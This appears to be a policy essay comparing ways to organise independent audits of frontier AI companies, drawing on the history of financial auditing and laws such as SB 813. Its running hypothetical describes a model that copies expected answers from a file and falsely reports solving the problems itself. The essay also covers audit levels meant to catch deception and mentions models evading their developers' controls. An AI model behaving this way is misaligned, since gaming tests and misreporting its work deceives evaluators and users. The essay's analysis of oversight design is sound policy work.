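Financial auditors had agreed-upon accounting rules and decades of experience, and still failed badly. Before 2002, the managers of an American public company usually chose its auditor in practice, and the company paid the auditor. The profession's own association wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed each other's work.

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Around the same time, Deloitte finished its peer review of Andersen and gave the firm a clean report. Deloitte belonged to a small group of firms that took turns reviewing one another, and AI evaluators would be in a similar position if they checked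 only one another.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years. The Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Compulsory fees on public companies provide most of its funding, so it doesn't need to please auditors.

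Some evidence suggests that these inspections work. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that refused to allow PCAOB inspections. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised experiment in Gujarat, but both suggest that auditors do better work when somebody might check it.

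Inspections haven't made poor audits rare. The PCAOB judged that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% the year before. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB concentrates on risky ones. Also, an audit with weak evidence can still reach the right answer.

KPMG cheated its inspectors by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from people it had hired from the regulator. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission shut down the audit practice of BF Borgers, a small firm it accused of faking work that affected more than 1,500 company filings.

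Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. Such a body would need records to inspect. American financial auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, so an inspector can retrace what they did. In Illinois, a developer can restrict what its auditor copies, writes down or keeps. The developer must keep the full report, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the auditor's notes. Someone checking an Illinois audit two years later might find a signed conclusion and little of the evidence behind it.

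## Ways to organise outside evaluation

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell different kinds of AI company audits apart. An organisation can say it audited a company after querying a single model for three weeks or after spending years inside the company reading its internal messages.

### AI Assurance Levels

| Level | What the auditor examines | Access | Time | What the audit can catch |
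|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the company's decisions about it | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, filters on or off, a few internal documents | Usually a few weeks, at most a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider safety practices | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, staff interviews | Months at least | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, broken promises in the areas examined |
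| AAL-3, high | Anything the company does | White-box access, training data, internal messages about safety, all relevant staff | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major training runs the company hasn't disclosed |
| AAL-4, very high | Anything the company does, on the assumption that it may be trying to cheat | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, inspections at short notice | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |

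An auditor at AAL-1 accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. She might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 she would also rerun some of the company's own tests to confirm that staff ran them as described, and check that the model she tested is the one customers get. At AAL-3 she would follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is based partly on arms control, because the researchers think the United States and China might one day need to verify each other's promises about AI.

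The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, whether or not it is favourable to the company. An AAL-3 audit might establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice reached AAL-1, and conceded that some other fields wouldn't count work at that level as an audit. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

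METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic, which used internal company data and staff interviews, came close to AAL-2 in some respects. But METR studied the speed of research rather than the company's safeguards, and Anthropic dropped the check on how it allocated its computing power. An AAL-2 auditor would expect to see that sort of record.

These levels are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues proposed in the same month, but the two sets differ. For example, AAL-1 includes the data behind a model's word probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2.

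### A model that hides its cheating

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. An outside evaluator gives the model a set of programming problems, and it does well. When she reads the transcripts, she finds that on several problems the model found the file of expected answers, copied from it, and reported that it had solved the problem itself. She wants to tell the public and to have the developer fix the model before anyone relies on it. Her chances of achieving either depend on who hired her and what rules she works under.

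| Design | Could she find the cheating? | Could she publish it? | Who would pay her next year? | Who could delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer picks its evaluators | Yes, if her contract includes full transcripts | On the contract's terms | The developer, if it wants her back | The developer |
| Accredited private verifiers | Yes, if the rules guarantee that access | On the terms the law sets, if it sets any | A developer, unless it switches to another verifier | The developer, or a regulator with the legal power |
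| A pooled fund assigns evaluators | Only if the developer or a law lets her in | Yes, if the fund insists on it | The fund | The developer |
| Government examiners | Yes | If the government agrees | The taxpayer | The government |
| Insurers demand audits | Yes, if the insurer makes access a condition of cover | Probably not | The insurer or the developer | The developer, under pressure from the insurer |
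| Open research by many groups | Not before the release | Yes | Whoever funds her research | Nobody, since the model is already out |

### Evaluators the developer chooses

Developers now mostly choose their own evaluators, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, defends the practice. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) states that outside assessments can confirm a developer's own work, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise and staff the developer lacks. Developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep their assessments go. The Forum thinks some targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. It also holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, because a company's own teams know their systems best.

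The evaluator's chance of finding the cheating would depend heavily on which of these jobs she had. If the developer asked her only to review its testing methods on paper, she would probably miss it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such a review can't catch problems that appear only when someone runs the test. She might find it by rerunning the developer's tests. She would have the best chance if she could run her own tests and read the full record of what the model did.

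The White House accord leaves most of these choices with the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to audit against.

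The strongest objection is capture, where the evaluator comes to serve the company she is supposed to check because the company can hire someone else next year. In a September letter to Senate leaders, more than a dozen advocacy groups said that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They want compulsory, independent audits. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models itself and could gain work from such a rule.

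Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in Fortune that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies disclosed them. They believe no independent institution would have discovered the incidents otherwise. Andrew Freedman has an interest in the debate because he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a rival design, but the point is still valid.

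Developers' best defence of choosing their own evaluators is that few organisations can do this work, and a developer knows which of its models most need their attention. It also lets a company start at once. Every embedded assessment so far exists because a company agreed to it. These are good reasons to keep the arrangement while a better one is developed, but they don't help an evaluator who finds cheating that the client would rather not hear about.

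### Accredited private verifiers

Fathom, which takes no corporate money, wants to separate building a model, testing it and setting the standard. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the government decide what outcomes count as safe, and that licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Companies would opt in to get a trusted mark and a clearer legal position. Brundage and colleagues have a related plan, with tiered certificates for auditors and endorsements for specialities.

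California adopted a modest version when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies don't have to hire a verifier, and verifiers can charge market rates to the companies they assess as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive, and Fathom reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot.

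SB 813 would give the evaluator some protection against pressure to keep quiet. The state could suspend a verifier for material misrepresentations in its audit reports, so she would risk her designation if she left out the cheating at a client's request. But the bill wouldn't guarantee her access to transcripts or require her to publish her findings. Her annual report to the state would cover her methods, governance and funding, but wouldn't have to mention any client's model.

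Certificates can give false reassurance, and an early draft of SB 813 made that danger worse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that would have given companies civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A developer could have passed the audit, released the cheating model and owed no damages to the people it harmed. The Reason Foundation supported the bill's market approach in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, but urged caution about who would certify a company's good faith.

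The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer could still cite a clean audit in court, but its opponent could respond that the auditor missed something or that the developer ignored the auditor's warning. The agency must also publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Customers may never read that notice, so the certificate should state its expiry date and what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once their main assumptions stop being true, which could happen within days for a frontier model.

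Competition also gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. A verifier that fails many clients may lose them to a more lenient one, much as a polluting factory could once choose a friendly inspector. Fathom answers that governments can revoke a verifier's licence. It praised the original FRONTIER Act for including this power, which it said would let the government act when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This could work well for ordinary faults, because customers would soon run into them. It is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because it might take a catastrophe to show that a verifier was careless. Inspectors would have to repeat a sample of each verifier's tests instead of waiting for a failure.

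### What a verifier could set in motion

Federal proposals would give verifiers more power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations, with a government regulator that could block a dangerous model.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test each company periodically, and the company could pay them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's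 controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

Hidden cheating on a programming test would almost certainly not qualify. It is worrying because a model that conceals small things may later conceal large ones, but the damage is not imminent. The evaluator would then have no duty to tell the government, and the government would have no power to wait for a fix. If she did find something that qualified, and finished her work on the day of the release, she could legally report it three days after the public got the model.

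Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suggests it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Politico that these are sensible policies, which the company has promoted since June. A high threshold protects developers from officials who might block a model on thin evidence, but the government could also have milder powers for lesser findings, such as ordering a retest. Commenting on the original FRONTIER Act, Fathom similarly asked for tools that would push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

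Massachusetts could require testing by independent evaluators before Congress does. In July, the state Senate passed a bill that would require the most capable models to be tested for catastrophic risks, but the House version has no AI provisions. According to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026), the bill will fail if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

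### A pooled fund that assigns evaluators

Under this design, developers or other donors pay into a common fund, and the fund decides who tests whom. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government money to paying Accenture itself. Brundage and colleagues say that someone other than the audited company must pay for an AAL-3 audit. The best evidence for the idea is the Gujarat experiment, where a package of changes that included central payment and random assignment made pollution auditors much more honest.

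The evaluator could report the cheating without worrying about her next contract, because the developer wouldn't be awarding it. The fund could also include publication in her contract. But a developer that disliked the assigned team could refuse to give it access to the model, unless a law or the developer's agreement with the fund prohibited this.

A fund could also spread the cost fairly. A $1 million AAL-2 audit costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. If contributions rose with revenue, the largest developers would pay most of the cost. One audit a year for each of 15 companies would cost at least $15 million, compared with the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in its work with Accenture.

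A fund can pool money more easily than expertise. If it needs a specialist in deceptive models, there may be only two qualified teams, one of which already works inside the company being evaluated. The fund could draw at random from a short list for each speciality and exclude anyone with a recent contract, but the draw makes no difference if the list has only one name. The fund's managers would also be an attractive target for lobbying, so the companies that pay the most shouldn't get the most votes on how the fund spends its money.

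### Government examiners inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would move evaluation from private evaluators to the government. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before the companies' own staff could use them and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

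An examiner with these powers would be best placed to deal with the cheating model. She would probably find the problem months earlier, before the developer had started using the model on its own code, and her employer could stop the release. She might be less free than a nonprofit to tell the public, because officials may classify a finding or prefer not to embarrass a company whose success matters to the country.

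An agency can also be too small for the job. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework, warned that a compulsory check before release is only as effective as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's staff and tools, which must keep up with every frontier model. If the center falls behind, it has to delay releases or approve models it has barely examined. But the institute also noted that there are only about five frontier labs, and thought that government testing at that scale could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors, which would first have to be created.

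That reply is stronger than it looks, because private evaluators face the same shortage of experts. Five resident teams of ten would need 50 people, who would be hard to recruit on government pay, but a state could easily afford them.

Political capture is a harder problem. A president could go easy on a friendly company or punish one that had criticised him, and a new government could immediately replace the examiners' managers. When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, Anthropic said officials gave it no written details of the fault. A right of appeal and a duty to give written reasons would help. The bill's sponsors promise due process, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so these protections would come too late for a model due out in two weeks.

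### Insurers who demand audits

An insurer that expects to pay for an AI company's accidents has a reason to find out how careful the company is. Brundage and colleagues want national governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to benefit.

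The insurer could make an audit with full transcripts a condition of cover. If the evaluator reported the hidden cheating, the insurer could raise the premium, exclude damage by autonomous agents or refuse to renew. A developer might take this more seriously than a critical blog post, particularly if it needed cover to win government contracts. The public would probably not learn of the findings, since an insurer has little reason to publicise its client's weaknesses.

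Insurers learned to inspect steam boilers in the nineteenth century, when boilers exploded often enough to show what made them dangerous. Frontier AI has caused few comparable losses for them to learn from. The worst accidents could also cost far more than any policy would pay. An insurer whose liability stops at $500 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so its audits would focus on common losses it can afford to cover, such as leaked customer data.

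This objection seems decisive against relying on insurers to prevent catastrophes. Defenders of insurance can fairly reply that many precautions protect against both catastrophic and ordinary losses. An agent that conceals its failures is a bad risk for an insurer even if the worst it ever does is wreck a client's database.

### Open research by many groups

Longpre and colleagues' safe harbor proposals point towards a system in which many unaffiliated groups test whatever they can access, with no official evaluator. Cotra's argument for publishing evidence also fits this design, because published evidence would let scientists outside the companies check claims themselves.

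Only a group with an arrangement with the developer could have found the cheating two weeks before release. A university team might find it a month after release, publish the transcripts the same day and let five other teams repeat the test. Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates shows how informative such work can be. But the team can't recall the model, and would have to hope that bad publicity or an alarmed customer persuaded the developer to act.

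Open research may come too late to prevent harm, which is a serious weakness for models that are dangerous before release. Its strength is that nobody can control all of it. A developer can drop one evaluator, and a government can silence its own examiners, but neither can easily stop dozens of groups with different funders from sharing their findings. Open research also trains the people that evaluators under every other design hope to hire.

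### Designs that fit together

A pooled fund and an accreditation scheme fix each other's main weaknesses. The accrediting body would decide who is competent, and the fund would choose among the accredited verifiers, so a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. Government examiners could hire the same specialists for subjects the civil service can't cover, much as the European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. University teams doing open research could test the certificates after a model's release. If they kept finding faults in models that one verifier had passed, the accrediting body would have a reason to inspect that verifier.

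Insurance works best alongside strong liability, because an insurer has little reason to audit a risk that no court will make its client pay for. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would expose their insurers to claims. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have reduced that exposure by granting immunity for certified models.

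Several of these designs can also set lighter requirements for smaller developers. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a draft federal bill that would require verification organisations to audit large developers twice a year. Smaller developers would mainly have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents within 15 days. The post also identifies a loophole for companies that build large models but have no revenue yet, and gives Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as an example. A threshold based on computing power alone would close the loophole, but it would also cover some companies that can't afford to be audited. A pooled fund could pay for their audits.

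With two weeks left before the release, the fund's evaluator in a combined system could report the hidden cheating to the developer and the regulator on the same day. The regulator, which needs only the power to order a short delay, would ask for a fix and a retest. A second accredited team would repeat the failed problems on the new version, and the evaluator would publish her finding with any dangerous details removed. This requires two qualified teams and a regulator who understands their reports, all available at short notice. Today the same few organisations would have to fill most of those roles.
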